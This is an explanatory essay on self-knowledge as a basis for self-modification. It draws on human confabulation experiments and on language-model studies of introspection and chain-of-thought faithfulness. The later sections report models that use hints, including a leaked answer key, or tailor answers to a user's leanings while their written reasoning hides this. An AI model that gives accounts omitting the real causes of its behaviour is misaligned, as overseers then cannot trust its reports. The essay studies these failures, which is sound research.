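# Unreliable self-knowledge as a basis for deciding changes to oneself

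## What an agent must know about itself to choose a change

In deliberate self-change, an agent chooses to alter its own code, weights, instructions, body, habits or values. People do this when they take up a habit or enter therapy. Some AI systems now do it too, mostly by rewriting the instructions or code they run on. The agent has to choose among many possible changes, and it usually relies on its beliefs about itself to do so. Those beliefs may be wrong, because people often misdescribe the causes of their own behaviour, and so do language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots and most current AI agents. How far this limits self-change is an open question, with evidence from philosophy, psychology and machine learning.

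### A model that blamed the wrong thing

In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) let a small language model, Qwen3-4B, revise its own written instructions. The model answered 180 reasoning questions while following them. One version contained a deliberately planted bad rule to write every count in words, such as "seven". The answer key used numerals, and accuracy on counting questions fell from 90% to zero. The model then received the instructions, one question it had failed, its response and the correct answer, and was asked to diagnose the error and write better instructions.

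The experiment produced 12 revisions in response to failures of this kind. The model's diagnosis mentioned the rule in seven of them, and in six of those it wrongly said that it had not followed the rule. It had answered "five" where the key had "5", and it explained the failure by saying that it "failed to follow the playbook's specific rule for counting questions". None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two stated the faulty rule more firmly than before.

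The request had told the model to keep the rules about answer format, which may have protected the faulty rule. When Rong He lifted that restriction, 1 of 11 revisions removed the fault, compared with none of 11 under the original wording. The samples are small and a single coder classified the diagnoses, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

The model lacked a correct *diagnosis*, an account of which part of the agent causes a given shortfall. Designers of other self-revising systems have met the same confusion. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes two systems, AutoManual and EmbodiSkill, that separate defective instructions from failures to follow sound ones, because a defective instruction needs rewriting, while an agent that neglects a sound one needs a reminder. But a diagnosis does not have to be right in every detail. Rong He had also planted a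 rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. In five cases out of six, the model wrote that it had applied this rule where it wasn't called for. That was strictly false, since the rule covered all arithmetic, but it identified the right line of the instructions. The model restricted the rule to questions that ask for rounding, and all five revisions repaired the failure.

An agent that has found the cause must still *predict* what an edit will do, including its side effects. In another part of the experiment, the model started from sound instructions with no planted rule. Of 27 working revisions, 14 fixed the question that had prompted them. On average, a revision repaired 28% of the earlier failures but broke 31% of the earlier correct answers. Because there were far more correct answers than failures, the overall score fell by 19 points. Most of the loss came from revisions that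 rewrote a line limiting the length of the reasoning and setting the format of the answer. More lenient scoring recovered about half of the loss. The model had been focusing on a mistake in reasoning, and nothing in the failed question indicated that formatting was at risk.

*Evaluation* is knowledge of whether the result is better by the agent's own standards. In the experiment, the answer key supplied this knowledge. Someone revising their habits or values has no such key. Even the counting case had two possible standards, because "five" was correct by the instructions but wrong by the key. An agent must know which standard it holds before it can judge which version is better.

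The remaining kind of knowledge, *detection*, is the agent's ability to notice later that something that used to work has broken. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, had AI agents write and improve programs for five kinds of task, including arcade games and report-writing, along with checks meant to flag trouble. The researchers then changed the environment. In four of the five domains, checks written by the coding agent Codex missed between 52% and 89% of the resulting failures. Codex could repair about nine-tenths or more of the missed failures once somebody called it back. Lack of ability does not fully explain the failures of detection either, because in the report-writing domain, new programs' checks missed 95% of failures under the standard instructions and none when Codex knew that a broken check was the only thing that would call it back. The study bears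 on self-change by analogy, since the programs changed while the agent stayed fixed.

These four kinds of knowledge roughly match the stages engineers use to describe self-improvement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into diagnosing limitations, generating candidate revisions, evaluating them and implementing the accepted ones. Prediction helps an agent decide which candidates are worth generating. Detection starts after implementation and, when it works, sends the agent back to diagnosis.

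### Self-models and their sources

A *self-model* is an agent's representation of its own states, abilities, tendencies and workings, whether or not it is accurate. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, use the word more strictly, to mean knowledge specific to the particular model. They conclude that language models have a theory of how AI systems behave but no self-model. In the broader sense, a generic theory that an agent applies to itself is also a self-model, though possibly a poor one.

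Beliefs about oneself can come from several sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Knowledge* describes Kate, who believes that she wants to live in the country because a friend with insight into her psychology told her so. The friend is mistaken, and Kate would prefer the city. Her self-model contains an error that did not come from introspection. *Introspection* is learning about one's own states or processes in a way that depends on those states and is not open to an outside observer. A man who learns that he is angry by seeing his face in a mirror has not introspected, because an observer could learn it the same way. Philosophers disagree about what else introspection requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Introspection* (2010), most hold that it concerns only one's own mind and only what is going on there now or was a moment ago.

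A *self-report* is anything an agent says about itself, however it came to say it. A self-report can therefore be true without coming from introspection. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer (the standard design of current language models) because its training included that description. Lindsey considers a report grounded if it would have changed had the internal state it describes been different, provided that the state's influence does not pass through the model's own earlier output.

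That last condition matters in a disputed case. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. At a low setting, Gemini answered correctly, citing the consistency of its recent replies. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection because a causal chain runs from the setting to the report. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) replies that an introspecting model should do better than a different model shown the same prompt and text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) summarises the result of that comparison as showing that Gemini-style reports of temperature rest on surface cues anybody could use. On the definition above, the model made an inference from its own behaviour,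 as people do when they notice themselves yawning and conclude that they are tired.

*Privileged access* is an advantage in knowing one's own states over an observer who has the same outside evidence. The usual example is hunger, since people can tell that they are hungry without watching what they do. The philosopher William Alston listed well over a dozen senses of the phrase, but this one is useful because researchers can test it. Results for language models are mixed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Even passing the test would not prove that a model can inspect its own states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that everything a language model does depends on its hidden states, so an answer can depend on them without the model having any separate capacity to inspect them.

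*Confabulation* is a sincere and plausible account of one's own behaviour that does not describe its actual cause. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) distinguishes it from lying, because the speaker believes the story, and defines it more broadly as an ungrounded account, which could still be true by luck. The narrower definition is more useful for self-change, because a lucky guess about the cause would guide an edit as well as knowledge would. Shoppers confabulate when they choose among four identical pairs of stockings and credit the colour or softness of the pair they picked. Gemini did something similar when Comșa and Shanahan asked it to write a poem about elephants and describe how it did so. Its account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Qwen3-4B's explanation of its counting failures also fits the definition.

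### States, tendencies and causes

A woman who feels uneasy before a phone call may know that she is uneasy (a current state), but not have noticed that she puts off most phone calls (a tendency), and she may be wrong about what makes her uneasy (a cause). Being right about one of these is weak evidence of being right about the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of mind generally doubt that people can introspect their character traits in the way they introspect some of their mental states, and the targets of introspection may not all be served by a single process. Even the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who did most to cast doubt on people's knowledge of the causes of their behaviour, allowed that people know their attitudes and present sensations with near certainty.

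Language models describe some of their own tendencies more accurately than others. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes work by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models to favour risky decisions and found that the models could then describe that tendency when asked. Blandfort and Pawar studied tendencies that had not been deliberately trained in, asking models, for instance, how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. Across nine evaluations, the models' answers correlated with their measured behaviour at only 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A model may be able to report a tendency that recent training made prominent and still know little about its ordinary ones.

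The kinds of knowledge that a self-change requires draw on these categories differently. Diagnosis requires knowledge of causes, while evaluation depends largely on present states, such as the agent's current preferences. Prediction requires knowledge of how the agent will tend to behave after the change, and that version of the agent does not exist yet. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar problem when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. An agent could therefore know its present states very well and still be badly placed to diagnose a fault or foresee the effect of a repair.

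### Access without understanding

An AI agent might seem to have an advantage over people here, since a program can read its own files. For a language model, those files contain mainly a very long list of numbers, the model's *weights*. Qwen3-4B has about four billion of them. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. When text comes in, the model combines it with the weights to compute new numbers at each of its many layers. These numbers are its *activations*, and they vary with the input. *Fine-tuning* is further training, usually on a narrower set of examples, that changes the weights and therefore the model's later behaviour. Editing the instructions changes the input, and therefore the activations, but not the weights.

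An agent with access to its own weights can read and alter every number in them without knowing what the numbers do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduces its research on the subject with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Like its makers, the agent can change any weight but has little idea which ones to change.

Readable text is easier to diagnose, but Qwen3-4B's counting failures show that a model can still get it wrong. The faulty rule was in front of the model in plain English, next to its own answer and the correct one, and any careful reader could have spotted the mismatch. The model needed to read better, not introspect better, to make that edit well, because a correct diagnosis required no knowledge of hidden states.

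In other cases the agent holds useful information that it cannot report. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes three kinds of information: information that someone examining a system's internals could in principle recover, information that shapes which conclusions the system keeps, and information that the system can use when judging its own reasoning. Information can fit one of these descriptions without fitting all three. Agolli cites work by Hadas Orgad and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from a model's activations whether its answer was correct. For one model on one set of questions, the probe scored 0.85 and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes transferred poorly from one set of questions to another, so their advantage may be limited to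 questions like those they were trained on.

A probe is an *interpretability tool*, a method that describes or alters a network's internal computation without relying on the network's own report. Other tools alter the computation instead of describing it. For example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control text, and added the difference to the model's activations as it processed an unrelated prompt. In principle, an agent could use such tools to study itself much as an outside researcher does.

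### The argument against relying on self-knowledge

If self-models are as unreliable as some of this evidence suggests, there is a case for expecting little from deliberate self-change. It runs as follows:

1. A beneficial self-change needs diagnosis, prediction and evaluation.
2. The agent draws these from its self-model.
3. Self-models are often wrong about causes.
4. Nothing else makes up for the error.
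5. So deliberate self-changes will be poorly targeted.

The opening premise holds only as a claim about what makes a change reliably beneficial, since a random change sometimes helps. The rounding rule also suggests that an inaccurate diagnosis may be good enough if it leads the agent to the right part of itself. The claim that agents draw on their self-models can be challenged too, because an agent can instead consult test results or people who know it well. Whether self-models are often wrong about causes is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between people and language models.

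The most disputed claim is likely to be that nothing else can make up for an agent's errors about itself. Interpretability tools might, and so might *selection*, which means testing altered versions and keeping those that score better, whatever the reason for proposing them. Selection needs an evaluation but hardly any diagnosis, so an agent that can try 200 edits on copies of itself may do well without knowing why any of them works. A person deciding whether to leave a profession cannot test copies of themselves. And if an agent changes its own values, the altered version may judge the result by a different standard from the one the agent held when it chose.

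## How well people explain their own behaviour

The argument against relying on self-knowledge assumes that self-models are often wrong about causes. Psychologists have tested that assumption on people for more than half a century. An older generation had hoped to build a science on introspection, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that effort collapsed in the 1920s because two people could report different things about their own minds and nobody else could check either report. Explanations of behaviour are easier to check, because an experimenter can vary one feature of a situation and see whether people behave differently. If they do, the feature is a cause, and the experimenter can compare it with the causes people name.

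### Causes that people miss

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gathered the results of many experiments on how well people explain their own behaviour and added several of their own. In one of these, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when interviewers asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everybody said no.

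People can remember a cause and still not connect it with what they did. In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task in which they had to name a detergent, for example. Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the frequency of the expected answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for instance, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. Some of them may have been right, since about half of the expected answers would have come up without the cue. Nisbett and Wilson concede more generally that the cause they manipulated may not have been the most important one.

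In an experiment published in 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. Most could not find one of the solutions, which was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. Maier then casually set a cord swinging, and people typically had the idea within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third said this hint had helped them. Some participants had also watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found did not help anyone. All of them said the twirling had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

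People also make the opposite mistake and credit things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson asked 152 students to read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage had no detectable effect on the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact.

These experiments do not show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected errors. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

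Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), object that many experiments of this kind test awareness badly. They argue that a good test involves questioning people promptly about whatever drove their decision, and is sensitive enough to detect what they know. They doubt that the stockings experiment meets this standard. Shoppers who inspect goods one after another may follow a rule such as "prefer the next one if it is no worse". Position would then affect only the order of inspection, and the shoppers would be right to deny that it had influenced them directly. Nisbett and Wilson had also suggested that a habit of shopping around might explain the effect. The objection makes the shoppers' denials weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge. But the shoppers did not mention any such rule when asked for their reasons, and they credited qualities such as knit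 and sheerness, which were the same in all four pairs.

The timing and wording of the question matter too. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, contrast thinking aloud with describing or explaining one's thinking. Someone adding up a bill can say each subtotal as it comes to mind. On Ericsson and Simon's theory, this should leave the thinking unchanged, because the person is attending to the subtotals anyway. A request for reasons makes the person retrieve or construct something new. Nisbett and Wilson asked for reasons, and they asked after the event. They accept that people might do better if an experimenter interrupted them mid-process or coached them in introspection.

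Thinking aloud would help someone learn what goes through their mind before they light a cigarette, but it is less certain to reveal why they light it, because the cause may never be among the thoughts they notice. A shopper could comment aloud on each pair of stockings without realizing that the last pair's position made them more likely to choose it.

### Shared theories of behaviour

If people do not observe the causes of their behaviour, they must explain it in some other way. Nisbett and Wilson propose that they use theories shared within their culture to judge how plausibly a given cause would produce the response. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked had been present. Such theories are often true, and so are many explanations based on them. But an outsider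 who holds the same theories should be able to explain the behaviour just as well, and so might a language model that had learned them from human writing.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre and then made four judgements about the applicant. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women said how much each detail had influenced each judgement. Other people, who had not seen the file, said how such details would influence their own judgements. The table gives the correlations.

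| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' explanations and actual effects | Readers' explanations and outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers explained their judgements of intelligence very accurately, but their explanations of their other judgements were almost entirely inaccurate. The outsiders gave much the same answers in both cases, and their predictions about intelligence correlated with the actual effects at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a highly accurate explanation is no evidence of introspective awareness if an outsider can equal it. The readers therefore showed no privileged access to the causes of their judgements.

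The comparison has weaknesses, though. Each correlation covers only five details and compares group averages. If the spilled coffee made one reader warm to the applicant and put another off, and both knew it, the averages would not show what they knew. Critics also objected to the statistical tests, and when they reanalysed the data, they found clear evidence that people had access to their mental processes.

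Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured each person's accuracy separately, which avoided the problem of averages. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size or kitchen quality. The researchers calculated from the choices how much weight each person had placed on each attribute, then compared these weights with the ones the person reported afterwards. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. When asked to predict the result for homes, 147 decision scientists guessed 0.44 on average.

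Accuracy was easier for about half the participants in the home studies, who had relied on a single attribute and only had to name it, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. People knew less about their method of choosing, such as whether they had given graded weights to the attributes or treated all the relevant ones as equally important. Between 35% and 47% described their method fully correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Those who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than the rest, so people may not be able to tell whether they are among the more accurate ones.

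Morris and colleagues repeated the comparison with outsiders, but gave the outsiders much more information. Each observer saw all 100 of another person's choices and earned more money for describing that person's weights more accurately. The choosers still described their own weights more accurately, with average correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. This is much better evidence for privileged access than Nisbett and Bellows found against it.

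Choosers might have had the advantage because they remembered similar decisions or knew their general tastes, rather than because of introspection. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap, since people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. But the task favoured self-knowledge, because the table displayed the possible causes and participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing.

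Farber (2026) found much less accurate self-knowledge in choices between foods, which also varied on nine attributes. Only 12.9% of 471 people correctly named the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, barely more than the 11% expected from guessing. However, each person made only 27 choices. Morris and colleagues had used 100 because their simulations showed that measuring one person's weights accurately took a large number of choices. Farber may therefore have mismeasured some people's weights and counted their correct answers as wrong.

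Nisbett and Wilson's theory can explain much of this. They expected people to be right about causes that are noticeable and plausible, such as the size of a home, but not about causes that are neither, such as the position of stockings on a table. They would have had more trouble predicting that choosers would do better than well-informed observers, because they thought people might only rarely know of reactions peculiar to themselves.

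### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Some striking confabulations come from people whose brain hemispheres were surgically disconnected to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken claw and a snowy scene at the same time, so that only his left hemisphere received the claw and only his right received the snow. He then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand, which his left hemisphere controlled, and a shovel with his left hand. His left hemisphere also produced his speech, but it had no information about the snow. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

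Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter", which NEJM Clinician describes as a hypothetical process in the left frontal cortex that makes sense of events, even for the wrong reasons. The patient's answer shows that a person can explain their behaviour fluently without any information about its cause. It is weaker evidence about people with intact brains, because surgery had cut the route that normally carries this information.

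Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), working in Sweden, devised a way to study similar explanations in people who had not had surgery. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when every later sign of detection was counted. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought had attracted many citations but no research programme.

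The explanations participants gave may matter more than how often they noticed the swap. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between reasons for real choices and reasons for swapped ones. Some participants cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as liking the smile when the face they were shown was solemn. This does not show that people's reasons for their real choices are false. But an explanation's confidence and detail seem to be a poor guide to whether it is true, and someone deciding what to change about themselves may have little else to go on.

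Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people can also disown a choice they did make. Participants who reached the face they wanted through an incorrect action rejected it with very high confidence, and their later preferences changed as a result. They seem to have taken what they did as evidence of what they wanted.

All the detection rates depend on people speaking up when they notice a swap. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many do not. They swapped pictures on a computer screen while measuring participants' pupils, then told participants about the swaps and asked which pictures had been involved. In an experiment with colour photographs, 41 people reported 56% of the swaps as they happened and later identified 83% of those they had not reported. Their pupils had widened at the unreported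 swaps too, as pupils tend to do when people are surprised. Some participants had assumed they had pressed the wrong key, and others that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

Eight of the ten who never objected said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. If they knew it was not the one they had picked, they were not confabulating, because they did not believe their own account.

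The result was less clear when Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, as most earlier experiments had. The 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. They may have missed the rest, or noticed them and then forgotten, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Politeness probably also explains some of the silence. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* describes three experiments in which people were more likely to report a swap when the experimenter seemed less reliable. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, the detection rate among adolescents was about 10% at the time and about 56% afterwards. The original 13% therefore probably understates what people notice, by an amount that depends on the materials and the setting.

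Better questioning can also help people detect swaps. In *A first person access*, Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment, but had an expert interviewer guide participants through describing some of their choices. Participants detected 80% of the swaps involving those choices. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but can become aware of it through specific mental acts. If so, introspection is partly a skill, and someone planning a change to themselves could improve at it. But a guided interview also makes people dwell on what they chose, so they might remember the face better without knowing any better why they preferred it.

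### Confidence in one's own introspection

People seldom treat explanations of their own behaviour as guesses. The psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues have described the *bias blind spot*, the tendency to think oneself less biased than other people, and the *introspection illusion*, the tendency to trust one's own introspection as evidence while discounting other people's. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross told students that people tend to rate themselves too favourably. Most of those who had just rated themselves above average insisted that their ratings were accurate, and some thought they had been too modest.

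In *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior* (2007), Pronin and Matthew Kugler traced the blind spot to the evidence people use to judge bias. Participants judged their own bias more by their thoughts and motives than by their behaviour, but did not judge other people this way. The blind spot persisted even when observers had access to the other person's thoughts. It disappeared after participants learned how much of human judgement happens outside awareness.

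The introspection illusion can stop a person from seeing a need to change. A manager who wonders whether he favours men when hiring may look for a prejudiced motive, find none and conclude that there is nothing to fix. A list of the people he has hired would be better evidence. Pronin and Kugler's result suggests that people can learn to distrust introspection in general, but doing so would not tell the manager which bias he has.

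Ordinary experience does little to correct such errors. Nisbett and Wilson describe an insomniac who blames stress. He can always find some stress in his life, and if he sleeps well during the worst week of the year, he can decide that exhaustion overcame his insomnia. They suspect that insomniacs overlook smaller causes, such as an overheated room or irregular hours, because a serious problem seems to need a serious cause. Sleeping in a cooler room for a few weeks would test his explanation better than further reflection.

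### Where self-reports hold up

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that people can introspect perceptions and mental images, but that they know their own attitudes, such as beliefs, only by interpreting themselves, with the same ability they use to read other people's minds. His essay for the National Humanities Center, *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), says that people have some extra evidence in their own case, such as inner speech and visual imagery. This would be consistent with the results of Morris and colleagues, because choosers could have remembered inner speech from while they were choosing, which no observer could hear.

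Most people feel that they know their own attitudes directly. Peters (2017) sets out Carruthers's argument that people who confabulate an attitude do not notice that they are interpreting themselves. For instance, movements such as nodding can affect which attitudes people ascribe to themselves. People would therefore feel that they knew their attitudes directly whether or not they did.

Eric Schwitzgebel doubts even the part of self-knowledge that Carruthers leaves to introspection. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he argues that people make gross errors about their current conscious experience, even when they reflect on it carefully. When his wife tells him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes, he sincerely looks for anger, finds none and denies it. Yet he thinks she is usually right, because she reads his face better than he reads his own mind. He also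 notes that many people believe they see a wide area clearly, and are surprised by how close to the centre of their gaze a playing card must be before they can identify it. If Schwitzgebel is right, people may misjudge their present feelings as well as the causes of their behaviour. That would affect how they evaluate a change to themselves, since they often judge one by how it makes them feel.

People explain their behaviour most dependably when they are deliberately following rules they have learned. In the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could report, at least roughly, how they weighed different kinds of evidence. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to their training, which had explicitly taught them what to look for. People also explain their choices well when they have just chosen between options with clearly labelled attributes, as in the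 study by Morris and colleagues.

People's explanations of their behaviour fail more often when the cause does not look like a reason, such as the order in which things appear or the presence of other people. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present, yet participants denied this influence however the researchers asked about it. It is also easy to overlook something that did not happen, such as a colleague's failure to smile. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget what was present and fill the gap with their own theories of what causes behaviour.

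People's self-models are often wrong about some causes of their behaviour, but it is doubtful that this holds for others. Someone who asks why they keep choosing expensive flats may well get a useful answer from introspection. They are less likely to learn why they agree with whoever spoke last. Even with a correct diagnosis, they would still have to predict the effects of a change, which people also get wrong. Nisbett and Wilson point out that people who knew about an effect of position or order would try to correct for it. The influences that remain are therefore disproportionately ones the person has not noticed, which introspection is least likely to find.

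## How well language models explain their own behaviour

Language models learn from human writing, in which people often explain their own behaviour. A model can therefore produce a convincing account of its own behaviour by repeating what people usually say in similar situations. Researchers can check these accounts more thoroughly than a person's, because they can repeat a question with one detail changed and record the numbers the model computes while answering.

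### How a model adds

Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 when it has to reply with only the answer. Their interpretability tool breaks the model's activations into *features*, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. The tool also estimates how features affect one another.

Haiku used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the total, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for totals near 92. The other handled only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to features for totals ending in 5. Together the paths gave 95, which is correct.

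The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. When they traced the sum again in this longer exchange, they found the same two paths. Haiku's account was a confabulation, much like the shoppers' remarks about the knit of identical stockings.

The researchers think the mismatch arises because training teaches the two skills separately. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add because training adjusts its weights until the answers are right. That process doesn't favour the schoolbook method.

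Researchers also tested whether the last-digit feature affects Haiku's answers. The same feature is active when Haiku completes the year in certain academic citations, apparently by adding the volume number to the year the journal began. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature controls the last digit.

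This example covers one sum and one old model, and the trace simplifies what the model computes. It shows that a model can misdescribe its own method, but not how often models do so. Haiku was also asked for only the answer. If it had written out the addition column by column, the schoolbook method would at least have described the written steps.

### Influences missing from written reasoning

Most leading models are now *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. Because the chain of thought comes first and can affect the answer, it is more likely to describe the answer's real cause than an explanation written afterwards. Researchers test it much as Nisbett and Wilson tested people. They add something to sway the answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

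In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions, including a suggestion from the user and an answer key the model was apparently not supposed to see. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Chen and colleagues also tested models that had come to use hints more during training because doing so earned rewards, and the reasoning of these models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

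Young repeated the hint tests on 12 open-weight models. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and it counted as an influence only if the model switched to that answer. The models switched 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its rate.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's tests, nearly double the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed, but much of the difference could come from how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. They usually have another language model judge this. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the reasoning acknowledged a professor's supposed opinion in 53.9% of cases. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of models, gave 97.3%.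 Other researchers who tried to reproduce the original R1 result came close to it with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found acknowledgements far more often in the same text. The exact percentages therefore mean little, and it is safer to conclude only that reasoning models often acknowledge an influence but also often fail to mention it.

Newer models still have this problem. In 2026, researchers ran similar tests on thirty models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all of them followed some incorrect hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed the hints relatively often but rarely acknowledged them. However, the researchers could see only summaries of these models' reasoning, which may have omitted the acknowledgements. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning is a good reflection of what the model does next, but a model can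 do exactly what its reasoning says even when that reasoning omits what led the model to act that way.

All thirty models were less likely to acknowledge a hint when it was correct than when it was wrong. This difference is partly an artefact, because the researchers could test a correct hint only on questions the model had previously got wrong. A model sometimes gets such a question right on a second attempt without help. When the researchers removed the questions that models got right this way, the difference shrank but did not disappear. The rest may arise because a model can easily build a sound argument for a correct answer, which leaves no obvious missing step for the hint to supply.

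A model that doesn't mention a hint may still have information about the hint's influence. Young searched for words associated with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The hint came up in 93% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may also be following the conventions of exam answers, which seldom discuss what influenced the candidate. Either way, an agent that reviews its past mistakes would do better to keep its reasoning as well as its answers.

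These hints may also be an unusually hard test, because a model can copy the hinted answer without working anything out in writing. An influence that requires several steps of calculation would be harder to use without showing some of those steps in the text.

### Influences that arrive through tools

The hints in these experiments were part of the question, but an agent gets much of its information by opening files or searching messages. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether this makes a difference. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, together with evidence of the user's own leanings. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result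 of a tool call.

Overall, 43% to 58% of answers took the user's side, depending on the condition. In every model's reasoning, a stated decision to tailor the answer was less common when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less common when the model had to infer the user's leanings from raw material. The difference between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models.

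Gema and colleagues also calculated how often a model follows the user's leanings without saying so:

*unacknowledged share = share of answers that follow the leaning × (1 − share of those whose reasoning acknowledges it)*

If half of a model's answers follow the user's leanings and the reasoning acknowledges this in 60% of them, then 20% of all answers follow the user's leanings without acknowledging it (0.5 × 0.4). For every model, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the evidence came through a tool. Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the difference in seven models and widened it in four.

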